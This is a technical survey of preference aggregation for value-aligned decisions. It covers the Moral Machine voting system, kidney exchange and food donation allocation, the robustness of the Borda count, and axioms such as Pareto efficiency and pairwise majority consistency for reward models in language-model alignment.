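Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the learning step on simulated voters with ten features. They drew each voter's true weights at random around a common mean and generated her answers from the Thurstone–Mosteller model. For 100 sets of five alternatives, they applied the Borda count to the mean profile of 20 voters, once with the voters' true weights and once with weights fitted to their answers. They repeated the experiment 50 times. The table shows how often the two winners matched, in this setting and when one part of the design changed.

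| Setting | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These figures measure how well the method recovers a group's choice when people have linear utilities and normal errors, but they don't test whether people do. The Moral Machine data are also harder to learn from than the data in any row of the table, with more features and only about 14 comparisons per voter. But there are far more voters, and part of the error in their individual models cancels out when the models are combined.

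Fourteen comparisons can even be too few for a maximum likelihood estimate to exist. Each comparison depends on the difference between two lists of features. If the 14 differences are linearly independent, as they easily can be with 23 features, some set of weights fits all of a voter's answers, whatever they were. Doubling those weights raises the likelihood, so it has no maximum. The same problem arises when an alternative never wins. Noothigattu and colleagues mention no prior or penalty that would prevent it. Without one, the size of a voter's weights, and so her influence on the average, depends on when the fitting program stops.

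They acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models. They point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who assumed the voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help estimate each person's model. This approach predicted the Moral Machine comparisons more accurately.

A second test checked the averaging step by comparing the averaged model with Borda on the mean profile. With simulated voters whose true weights were known, the two agreed in up to 93.9% of cases, and agreement rose with the number of voters. Computing the mean profile of the 1.3 million Moral Machine models would have taken too long, so Noothigattu and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly picking a voter at random and drawing a ranking from that voter's fitted model. Across 3,000 test cases, the Borda winner on this estimated profile matched the averaged model's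 choice 98.2% of the time with two alternatives, falling gradually to 95.1% with ten.

So reversals like the one in the 60–40 case seem to be uncommon in these data, at least when the test cases aren't chosen to be close. But both sides of the comparison use the same fitted models, so if those models misrepresent the voters, both winners can be wrong and still match. The 98.2% therefore doesn't measure agreement with what 1.3 million people would have chosen, which Noothigattu and colleagues say nobody knows. The benchmark also assumes Borda, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that other rules agree on the mean profile.

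They suggest that a mixture of several models might summarise the voters more accurately than a single model. The theory of swap-dominance would not apply to a mixture, and one would again have to decide how to aggregate.

### Averaging and minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how a minority fares when a system averages voters' weights. Their model has two groups, and all members of a group share the same weight vector. The minority makes up a share α < 1/2 of the population. Both weight vectors have length 1, and the differences between alternatives are equally likely to point in any direction.

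Two such arrows disagree about a pair of alternatives with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows, so the share of disputed cases that go the minority's way is

(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority)

The percentages below apply this formula.

| Minority's share of the population | Groups 30° apart | Groups 90° apart | Groups 150° apart |
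|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 39.8% | 37.4% | 25.5% |

Under averaging, the minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the two groups' preferences diverge. Feffer and colleagues criticize averaging for this. But averaging looks better when compared with a separate vote on each case, where the majority would win every dispute.

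The assumption that all arrows have the same length also matters. The actual system doesn't rescale the weights, so the lengths can differ. In the 60–40 case above, the minority has longer arrows and wins every dispute. Averaging can therefore favour either group, depending on how consistently each group's members answer.

Feffer and colleagues then suppose that each group chooses what to report. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that moves the average exactly onto its own true preferences. For example, suppose the groups are 90° apart and the minority makes up 30%. If both are honest, the average lies 23° from the majority's arrow. If the majority instead reports an arrow turned 25° further away from the minority, the average lands on the majority's true arrow and the minority wins no disputes. The minority can't improve on this, because its honest report already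 pulls the average as far as it can. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither group can gain by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium where each group settles on one report. If the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, no such equilibrium exists, because one group can always gain by changing its report.

They argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate to do this, as long as each person knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Visitors to a website in 2016 didn't have this information and had little reason to use it. The argument is stronger if a regulator announces that the answers will determine how cars behave.

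Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in the two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Choosing one person at random and following her preferences gives each group its proportional share and gives no one a reason to lie. Feffer and colleagues doubt that this method suits a decision as serious as the ethics of self-driving cars, and they cite economists who reject it because it leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues think that changing the mechanism won't reconcile conflicting values by itself, and that people also need ways to discuss their differences.

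### Objections to using the answers at all

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that visitors may be poorly informed or answer without much thought, but they argue that much of this noise cancels out in the last two steps. Averaging does reduce random errors, but it doesn't remove errors that most visitors share. The researchers also point out that voters can be better informed, as in a related project on food donations where the voters were people involved in the donations.

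Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the features are contentious too. Some people think gender and profession should not affect who lives, and the dilemmas leave out things that should matter, such as the probability and degree of harm. They regard some of these problems as shortcomings of a first implementation. They hope to add ethical and legal principles over time and use the vote only when those principles don't settle a case.

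Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that a visitor who must choose between killing a man and killing a woman can't answer that gender should be ignored. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, and allowed a random half to choose equal treatment. Of the people who had to choose a gender to save, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

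In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defended the Moral Machine, which they had created. Three of them had also worked on the voting system. They pointed out that the first two options in the survey contained the word "kill" and the third didn't. Bigman and Gray had run a second study that described the third option as deciding who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality stayed high, at 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for social status, but Awad and colleagues noted that it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points for half of the questions.

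After the 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine visitors could also set a slider for each dimension, such as age, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equality, in line with the weak preferences in the original results. Social status was the exception, because people favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but equal treatment on the sliders. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, which may have influenced where she left it.

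Awad and colleagues admit that the dilemmas gave people no way to state a preference for equality directly. But they add that anyone who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it when answering, and that if millions had done so, no age preference would have appeared in the results.

This reply works for the voting system only if nearly everyone answers that way. Suppose 90% of voters give age no weight and 10% favour the young. The average weight on age is small but positive, so when two groups of victims differ only in age, the car spares the younger group every time. The system treats the 90% as indifferent in such a case, although many of them may object strongly to a car that considers age at all. Choices between two accidents can't express that objection, because it is about the rule itself. Someone has to decide before the fitting starts whether to remove age from the list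 of features.

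## Kidney allocation and food donation: pooling comparisons or letting models vote

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, let the public choose the features. They asked 100 online workers to name four patient attributes that a kidney allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Eighty answers favoured considering age, 53 favoured aspects of health that people seem to control, such as diet and drug use, and 44 favoured other health conditions. The next attribute, having dependants, got only 18, so the researchers kept the top three. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which the researchers admit probably raised its count.

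They then pooled a second group's comparisons of patients into a single Bradley–Terry model. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, used virtual democracy for a similar problem, distributing donated food among charities. They fitted a separate model to each stakeholder and let the models vote on each donation.

### A tie-breaker for kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients whose donors are incompatible with them trade donors. An algorithm searches for the set of trades that gives a kidney to the most patients, and several sets may tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first patient can trade with either of the others, so one type B patient has to wait. In the standard algorithm, details of the software determine which one. Freedman and colleagues wanted to settle such ties using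 people's moral judgments.

Each of 289 workers compared all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients, which gave 8,092 answers. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Comparisons won | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
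| 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1 |
| 30 | rare | cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores are the values of e^(β_x) in the Bradley–Terry model, so the predicted chance that someone chooses one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. For the top patient against the second, this is 1/1.236, or 81%.

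The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. Among the sets of trades that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never uses the scores to choose between helping two patients and helping three, because nobody in the survey compared groups of different sizes.

Adding up the scores is questionable. If people choose one patient over another 90% of the time, the first patient's score is nine times the second's, but a kidney for the first patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much, because nearly everyone might choose a patient who is only slightly better in every respect. Freedman and colleagues raise this objection themselves about the top two patients, whose scores differ by a factor of more than four.

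The size of the gaps can change the outcome. Suppose one set of trades would help the first and last patients in the table, and another would help two patients like the second. The first set has the higher total score, 1.003 to 0.472. If the weights instead fell by the same small amount from each rank to the next, the second set would have the higher total.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, with 20 runs for each set of weights. Weights with equal steps between ranks gave almost the same match rates as the Bradley–Terry scores, so the order of the patients mattered far more than the size of the gaps. Without priorities, the algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every kind. With priorities, the overall rate stayed the same, but the algorithm matched patients like the first in the table nearly twice as often as patients like the last.

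Almost all of this change affected patients who are hard to match because they have type O blood or their donors have type AB. Patients in other pairs found a match about as often as before. The tie-breaker therefore mostly determines which hard-to-match patients receive a kidney.

Noothigattu and colleagues had this study in mind when they called pooling a leap of faith, but pooling didn't affect the order in this dataset. Every worker compared every pair once, so the Bradley–Terry order matches the order by total wins. If each worker's answers form a ranking, a Borda vote among the 289 workers would give the same order. The simulations suggest that little besides the order matters.

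The equal counts also rule out separability violations when surveys of this kind are merged, so pairwise majority consistency (PMC) is the only one of the four axioms that could fail.

### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff decided where each donation went, and on a busy day one person might handle more than 100. Because staff often chose convenient recipients, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

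Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each compared 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since they last received a donation. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions. The researchers fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model with linear utilities to each participant's answers. They also tried neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines, but the linear models predicted answers best.

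Participants could also write their own rule by assigning points to each feature. Of the 15 who compared their rule with the learned model, ten chose the learned model to represent them and five chose their rule. Fourteen of them had answered 50 new comparisons as a test. The learned models predicted 83% of these answers on average and the rules 78%, but the learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%. The two volunteers with the least accurate learned models had written rules that were more accurate by at least 20 percentage points.

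One participant preferred his rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than from decisions about individual cases. He didn't trust his test answers, so they couldn't show which model represented him better.

When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. Participants gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to the recipient organisations, 19% to the volunteers and 11% to the donors. Each staff member has about 15 votes out of 100, and each donor has fewer than two. The system displays the top twelve recipients, and a staff member makes the final choice.

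Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if all organisations receive the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all.

| | Staff decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
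| Median poverty rate in recipients' neighbourhoods | 18.3% | 21.6% |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm got most of the way to an even distribution while favouring poorer areas and shortening trips. The simulation included opening hours and the types of food each recipient accepts, but only some of the constraints that staff faced. The simulation also doesn't show that voting caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't run a pooled model or another voting rule on the same donations.

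### Prediction errors and the case for Borda

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models of the Moral Machine voters into one, and with that single model almost every reasonable voting rule chose the same alternative. The food charity has few voters and no need for split-second decisions, so it can consult each voter's model separately. The choice of voting rule then matters. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on the voters' true rankings.

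They assume that each voter has her own true ranking and that the learning algorithm draws her predicted ranking from a Mallows model around it:

Pr(predicted ranking) ∝ φ^d

Here d is the number of pairs that the predicted ranking puts in the wrong order, and φ is between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning more errors. Two alternatives next to each other in the true ranking keep their order with probability 1/(1 + φ), and alternatives further apart keep theirs more often. The Mallows model usually describes voters who all have an imperfect view of one true ranking. In this case, the voters' true rankings can differ, and the errors come from the learning algorithm.

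Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the food charity's models at about 90%, with roughly 100 comparisons per voter. If this were the accuracy for neighbouring alternatives, φ would be 1/9, and the model would almost never reverse alternatives that are far apart. They considered this too optimistic, so they applied the measured accuracy to the alternatives in positions 1 and κ of the true ranking, where κ can be any position from 2 to the last. With 90% accuracy and κ = 10, φ is about 0.71, and neighbours keep their order only 58% of the time.

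Their positive result is that Borda withstands such errors when the gap in scores is large enough. For any accuracy above 50% and any ε > 0, there is a constant T such that, if a's average true Borda score exceeds b's by at least 2s, where

s ≥ T κ log κ,

then the Borda count on the predictions of n voters puts a above b with probability at least 1 − ε^n.

The proof shows that an alternative moves down s or more places in one voter's predicted ranking with probability at most φ^s/(1 − φ), and the same bound applies to moving up. To reverse a gap of 2s between the average scores of a and b, either a's must fall by at least s or b's must rise by at least s. The errors of n independent voters would then have to total at least ns places in the same direction, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially as n grows.

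The negative result covers every PMC rule, including Kemeny's and Copeland's. For any φ between 0 and 1 and any number of alternatives above two, some electorates have true majorities that form one ranking but predicted majorities that almost certainly form another. The true majorities in these electorates lead by at least a fixed share of the voters, so adding voters doesn't help.

A small version of their construction shows why. Suppose 53% of voters rank a, b, c and the other 47% rank b, c, a, with φ = 1/9. The last column gives the model's predicted results for a large electorate.

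| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer a to b | 53% | 48.7% |
| Voters who prefer a to c | 53% | 56.6% |
| Voters who prefer b to c | 100% | 90% |
| Majority order | a, b, c | b, a, c |
| Borda order | b, a, c | b, a, c |

Voters in the larger group rank a directly above b, so the predictions reverse this pair for 10% of them. Voters in the smaller group rank b first and a last, and the predictions reverse the pair for only 2% of them. More errors therefore favour b than a, however many people vote.

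This is the strongest early argument against insisting on PMC, but the example also shows a weakness in the argument. Borda and the PMC rules give the same output on the predictions, so someone who considers the majority order correct gains nothing by switching to Borda here. Borda counts as robust only because it already ranked b above a on the true rankings, even though 53% of voters preferred a. The theorems compare each rule with its own result on error-free data, so a rule that always used alphabetical order would count as perfectly robust.

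The theorems also place different conditions on the electorate, and Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that the two results are not directly comparable. The positive result excludes alternatives with close Borda scores, while the negative result allows narrow majorities. PMC rules do better if narrow majorities are excluded too. If a share p of voters prefer a to b, at least p/(1 + φ) of the predicted rankings should place a above b on average. With enough voters, the predictions therefore preserve any majority larger than (1 + φ)/2. For φ = 1/9, this threshold is 55.6%, so only narrow majorities pose a risk to PMC rules.

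The threshold rises to 86% for φ = 0.71. Borda can still separate alternatives whose average positions are far enough apart, because the predictions rarely move an alternative far. Its advantage is therefore greatest when there are many alternatives and the models are bad at ordering neighbours. The food charity has hundreds of possible recipients, many of them probably similar, so Borda is a reasonable choice there.

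The paper's experiments tested only Borda, with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. Kahng and colleagues drew the voters' true rankings at random, either around one ranking or around a mixture of that ranking and its reverse. They then repeatedly added prediction errors and counted how often two alternatives swapped places. When all the true rankings were drawn around one ranking, no pair swapped for φ up to 0.3. Swaps did occur at higher φ, but in every setting they quickly became rare as the gap between the two alternatives' average Borda scores grew.

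The theory assumes that voters' models make independent errors, which is doubtful for the food charity because all the learned models use the same features and linear utilities. A staff member gave the example of a recipient who loves peaches and makes pies with them, which no model could take into account. If every model makes the same mistake, adding voters doesn't correct it. There are also only 23 models, with very unequal voting weights, so even if their errors were independent, they would cancel out only about as well as those of 12 voters with equal weights.

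### Pooling or voting

Pooling makes it easier to fit a model. Freedman and colleagues used 8,092 answers to estimate eight scores, one of which they fixed at 1. Lee and colleagues began with 40 to 50 answers per person and had to estimate a weight for each feature. In 2020, Noothigattu and colleagues suggested that their theorems might justify replacing individual models with a pooled one, which could be more accurate.

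But a model that estimates a group's average answers more precisely may still predict individual members' answers badly. The theorems cover the eight patients, whose scores can vary freely, but not the food charity's individual or pooled models, because those compute utilities from shared features.

Neither pooling nor voting guarantees PMC, but voting protects disagreement better. In a pooled dataset, someone who answers 150 questions contributes three times as much data as someone who answers 50, and if people compare different pairs, the fitted model can reverse a unanimous preference. With Borda, each person's model ranks every alternative, and the number of votes it gets doesn't depend on how many questions that person answered. If all the models rank a above b, the result does too. This is Pareto efficiency applied to the models, so it protects the voters only to the extent that their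 models are right.

A compromise is to fit one model that lets preferences vary between people. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) applied this approach to survey data from a research group at Duke University, using a method that economists had developed to study car purchases.

With individual models, a system can also explain a recommendation by showing who supports it. For each recipient, the food charity's system shows the recipient's Borda score, average rank among each stakeholder group and most distinctive features. Participants could also compare their own models with each group's average. Staff discovered that they disagreed with each other about whether to favour large organisations and that volunteers minded long drives less than staff had assumed, neither of which a pooled model would have shown.

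Showing people the disagreement didn't always reassure them. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, though she still considered the algorithm fair. Most participants said taking part made them see the algorithm and the charity as fairer. But they had volunteered for the study and spent hours with the researchers, so they may not be typical of the people such a system affects, and the clients who eat the food did not take part.

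### Do the answers represent what people think?

Both designs assume that the answers reflect preferences that outlast the survey. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this by showing participants some of the same pairs of kidney patients in several sessions. Some participants changed their answers, and according to the paper, a system trained on such answers may not match people's values.

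Instability also limits how accurate a model can be. Suppose someone who is repeatedly shown the same pair of patients chooses one of them 90% of the time. Two of her answers will agree only 82% of the time, and no model can correctly predict more than 90% of her answers on average. The accuracy of the food charity's models is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often participants would have repeated their answers.

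Random utility models assume that answers vary around fixed utilities, so they can't easily handle a change of mind. One of the food charity's volunteers sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones, then decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. The early answers weren't noisy readings of this later view. Lee and colleagues let participants answer new questions and retrain their models, which helps if people's views settle. Kahng and colleagues' theorems assume that views have already settled, because each voter has one true ranking that the model tries to predict.

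How people are asked can also affect which values they appear to hold. A member of the charity's staff thought about daily operations when she compared pairs and gave priority to travel time, but she gave priority to poverty and income when she wrote a rule. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons because she decided that practical concerns mattered most.

Easy comparisons provide little evidence about whether the models capture how people decide. In 19 of the 28 pairs in Freedman and colleagues' survey, one patient was at least as well placed on every attribute, so only nine pairs required workers to weigh one attribute against another. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) instead used three pairs in which values conflicted, and interviewers discussed the decisions with participants.

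Even perfect predictions on all 28 pairs wouldn't show that a model reasons as the person does. A worker might always choose the younger patient, look at drinking only if the ages are equal, and look at cancer only if both are equal. A linear model with weights of 4 for age, 2 for drinking and 1 for cancer reproduces all her answers. But if that model treats age as a number, the 40-year gap is worth 4 points and a one-year gap only 0.1. Given a frequent drinker aged 30 and a rare drinker aged 31, the model chooses the older patient and the worker chooses the younger.

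## What carried over to language-model alignment

The food charity's models computed utilities from features because each donation involves options that nobody has compared before. Reward models for language models do this on a far larger scale. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, often only once, and never compare responses to different prompts. If each response had its own separate utility, raising the utility of a response that won its only comparison would always improve the fit, so no maximum likelihood estimate would exist and the theorems of 2020 would not apply.

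Features avoid this problem. In the simplest version, the developer removes the last layer of a pretrained language model, uses that layer's inputs as the response's features, and fits one weight per feature. The fitted reward must then generalise from the responses, prompts and annotators in the dataset to new ones, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains.

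The reward is also only an intermediate step. Developers use it to train a policy, which is the language model's distribution over responses to each prompt. In the ideal case, the trained policy writes response y with a probability proportional to

π_base(y) · e^(β r(y))

where π_base(y) is the probability before this training, r(y) is the reward and β sets how strongly the training follows the reward. Suppose a has a reward 1 higher than b, but the original model writes b 20 times as often. With β = 1, the trained model still writes b about 7 times as often as a. With β = 5, it writes a about 7 times as often as b. An axiom about rewards therefore constrains how training changes the odds between two responses, but not which of them the model ends up writing more often.

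### Unanimous preferences

Position papers such as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argued for bringing social choice theory into alignment. Ge and colleagues proved theorems for a model in which each voter has a weight for every feature and ranks all the responses by their weighted sums. The learned reward must also be a weighted sum of the features.

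Ge and colleagues define Pareto efficiency differently from the 2020 paper. Noothigattu and colleagues had only counts, so they required a to rank above b when a leads b head to head and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every third alternative. Ge and colleagues know each voter's ranking, and they require a to rank above b whenever every voter prefers a. Each condition applies in some cases where the other doesn't. The first can apply when only a bare majority prefers a to b. But if every voter ranks x at the top, neither a nor b has any wins over x, so the first condition doesn't apply even when everyone prefers a to b.

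Bradley–Terry satisfies both versions of the definition when every response has a free utility, so the change of definition does not cause its problems. When every voter submits a full ranking and prefers a to b, a has at least as many wins as b against every x and no more losses. This is enough for the 2020 proof, in which swapping the utilities of two wrongly ordered alternatives raises the likelihood.

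Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, minimising the total loss over comparisons violates both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) for some voters and responses. Let ℓ(z) be the loss on one comparison, where z is the loser's reward minus the winner's. The theorem holds if some value of z gives a lower loss than a tie (z = 0) and ℓ is either convex and non-decreasing or strictly convex. It covers cross-entropy, hinge and exponential loss.

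A small example adapted from their construction shows what goes wrong. Two thirds of the voters give both features a weight of 1. The other third give the first feature a weight of −1 and ignore the second. Each voter compares every pair of responses and always picks the one with the higher utility.

| Response | Features | Utility to two thirds | Utility to one third | Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
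| a | (500, 0) | 500 | −500 | 0.87 |
| b | (300, 100) | 400 | −300 | 0.53 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | −0.0015 |

All the voters prefer d to c, but the fitted reward ranks c above d. Swapping the rewards of c and d while leaving a and b unchanged would raise the likelihood, as in the 2020 proof, but no pair of weights produces those rewards. The fitted weights are about 0.0017 for the first feature and 0.0001 for the second. Raising the second weight enough to bring d level with c would also raise b's reward by about 0.08, and b's reward already fits its comparisons well. Any change of weights that brings d level with c adds more than three times as much loss on the other comparisons as it removes from the comparison between c and d.

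The majority order is a, b, d, c, so the example violates PMC too. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the published proof contains a correctable error in a weight vector. The error appears to be in the vector (1, 1) given for the majority, which would make those voters prefer c to its copy. A larger second weight fixes it.

If there are at most d + 1 responses in general position, where d is the number of features, a linear reward can assign them any utilities and the 2020 theorem applies again. Training sets usually contain many more responses than that.

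### Better reward functions or better data

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, by Hollender and Kraiczy, shows that the failure can persist with more flexible reward functions. It can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. The proof fixes the degree or width first, then uses enough responses to exhaust the function's flexibility. For a polynomial of degree k, it uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses. The result doesn't show that a large reward model will reverse unanimous preferences on a typical dataset.

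Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles, rather than human annotators, as the voters. Some developers judge responses by a short list of such principles, for example helpfulness and harmlessness. A Pareto violation then means that a response that is less helpful and more harmful than another gets the higher reward. This is a more practical concern than a Pareto violation among thousands of annotators, who rarely agree unanimously. The approach resembles virtual democracy, with principles in place of stakeholders.

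They attribute the violations to a limit on how large the weights can grow. When voters disagree, large reward gaps increase the loss because some voters always prefer the response with the lower reward. Under this limit, comparisons that are common, or whose responses differ greatly in their features, have the most influence on the weights. In the table above, a and b differ from the other responses by hundreds of units, while c and d differ from each other by one or two.

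Changing the data instead of the reward function can secure Pareto efficiency. Suppose the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, for linear rewards and a broad class of convex losses, Pareto efficiency then holds if at least two voters have different directions. The guarantee also covers pairs of responses that nobody compared.

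Their proof replaces the swap with a rotation. Under uniform data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the learned weight vector and its angle to the voter's own vector. If the learned vector contradicts a unanimous preference, rotating it towards that preference without changing its length can reduce its angle to every voter's vector. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original vector wasn't optimal.

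Even when the difference vectors between compared items are spread uniformly over all directions, Bradley–Terry can violate Pareto efficiency if the vectors are longer in some directions than in others. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each vector before computing the loss, but covering all directions may require reweighting or new data. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and Hollender and Kraiczy have not yet derived how many comparisons a developer would need.

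PMC fails even on uniform data, though it may not be a desirable requirement there. If a share p of voters have one weight vector and the rest have another, PMC requires the first vector when p is above one half and the second when it is below. Near one half, a tiny change in the electorate would switch the reward from one vector to the other, when a compromise between them might be preferable.

### Majority orders with equal counts

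Ge and colleagues describe their PMC result as stronger than the 2020 one, which they say depends strongly on comparing some pairs more often than others. The examples in the 2020 proofs do have unequal counts, but the failure doesn't require them. With three alternatives, equal counts and uniformly distributed majorities, Bradley–Terry violates PMC in exactly one sixth of cases. It also violates PMC on the 21 ballots in the first section, which are full rankings. Ge and colleagues mention that Bradley–Terry with unrestricted rewards follows Borda and that Borda violates PMC, which together imply that the failure doesn't depend on unequal counts.

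Their theorem adds that PMC fails for linear rewards under every loss in their class. They also had to restrict the axiom to cases where some linear reward produces the majority order, because the features may rule that order out. In one of their examples, there are three features, and six of the seven responses have a single non-zero feature, equal to 1 or −1. The seventh has a value of 1/4 on every feature, so its reward is a quarter of the sum of the weights. One of the other six always has a higher reward, equal to the largest absolute value among the weights. So no linear reward can put the seventh response first, although a majority prefers it to each of the others.

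Ge and colleagues then tried a loss that depends only on which response the majority prefers in each pair. It resembles the loss on net preferences that Duchi and colleagues had proposed for search engines, and it satisfies PMC for the same reason. But it violates Pareto efficiency, as does every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. The proof uses nine responses, one of which wins a majority against each of the others but can't be ranked first by a linear rule. For any response ranked above it, five voters can have the same majority preferences and still all prefer the majority winner to that response. Since the rule uses only the majorities, it must give these voters the same ranking, which violates Pareto efficiency.

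Convexity isn't the cause, because the linear version of Kemeny's rule, which doesn't minimize a convex loss, can also reverse a unanimous preference. From the rankings that linear rewards can produce, this rule chooses the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. Ge and colleagues constructed 20 responses in seven groups, one with two responses and six with three, such that every linear reward must reverse the usual order within at least one group. Each of six voters reverses a different group of three, and all six rank the pair in the usual order. Reversing the pair contradicts 24 votes, 6 for the pair and 18 for the other groups, while reversing a group of three instead contradicts 30. The rule therefore reverses the pair, the only group on which the voters are unanimous.

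Ge and colleagues recommend leximax Copeland subject to Pareto. This rule fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward can place there, given the positions already filled and all unanimous preferences. It requires solving about one small linear program per pair of responses. The table shows how the restriction to linear rewards changes the main rules, using Ge and colleagues' definitions and assuming complete rankings without tied majorities.

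| Rule | Pareto, free rewards | Pareto, linear rewards | PMC, free rewards | PMC, linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | yes | no | no | no |
| Bradley–Terry on majority verdicts | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Kemeny | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Leximax Copeland | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Monotonicity and separability carried over in different forms. Ge and colleagues prove monotonicity only for the winner under their rule. If *a* ranks first and some voter moves it up, it still ranks first. The 2020 theorem covered *a*'s lead over every alternative, whether or not *a* was winning. In place of separability, Ge and colleagues use the weaker condition that Lederer calls reinforcement, which applies to complete rankings instead of single pairs.

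Linear Kemeny satisfies their separability axiom but not Pareto efficiency. It loses separability if it is forced to respect unanimous preferences, because adding voters who disagree about a pair removes the constraint on that pair. The two papers that followed, by Hollender and Kraiczy and by Nasipuri and colleagues, focus on Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency (PMC).

### Enforcing the axioms on data

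Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto assumes that every voter's ranking comes from a linear utility. Without this assumption, no linear reward may respect all the unanimous preferences, and the rule can fail to return anything. Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption and measure how far the reward has to depart from linearity. They give each response a a correction ε_a, called slack:

r(a) = θ · x_a + ε_a

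Here x_a is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. A linear program minimizes the total slack needed for the reward to respect every unanimous preference and every majority preference by at least a fixed margin. If the majority preferences form cycles, the program first drops enough of them to break the cycles, but never drops a unanimous one.

A solution always exists, since large enough slack can produce any ranking. But a response outside the dataset has no slack, so the guarantee covers only responses that voters have already compared. The linear part, which a developer would use for new responses, can still violate both axioms. A second program reduces these violations by adding a penalty for each preference that the linear part gets wrong or satisfies by too small a margin.

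Nasipuri and colleagues tested both programs on rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each run combined 500 randomly chosen groups, which gave 2,000 statements with 768 features each. The table shows the percentage of preferences that the linear part of each reward reversed.

| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
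|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, linear | 2.24 | 22.71 | 17.51 |
| Least slack | 0.65 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| Slack and penalty for violations | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.39 |

The rate of violations fell from 17.51% to 1.39%. The paper's "16.12% reduction" is the drop in percentage points, which amounts to about 92% of the violations.

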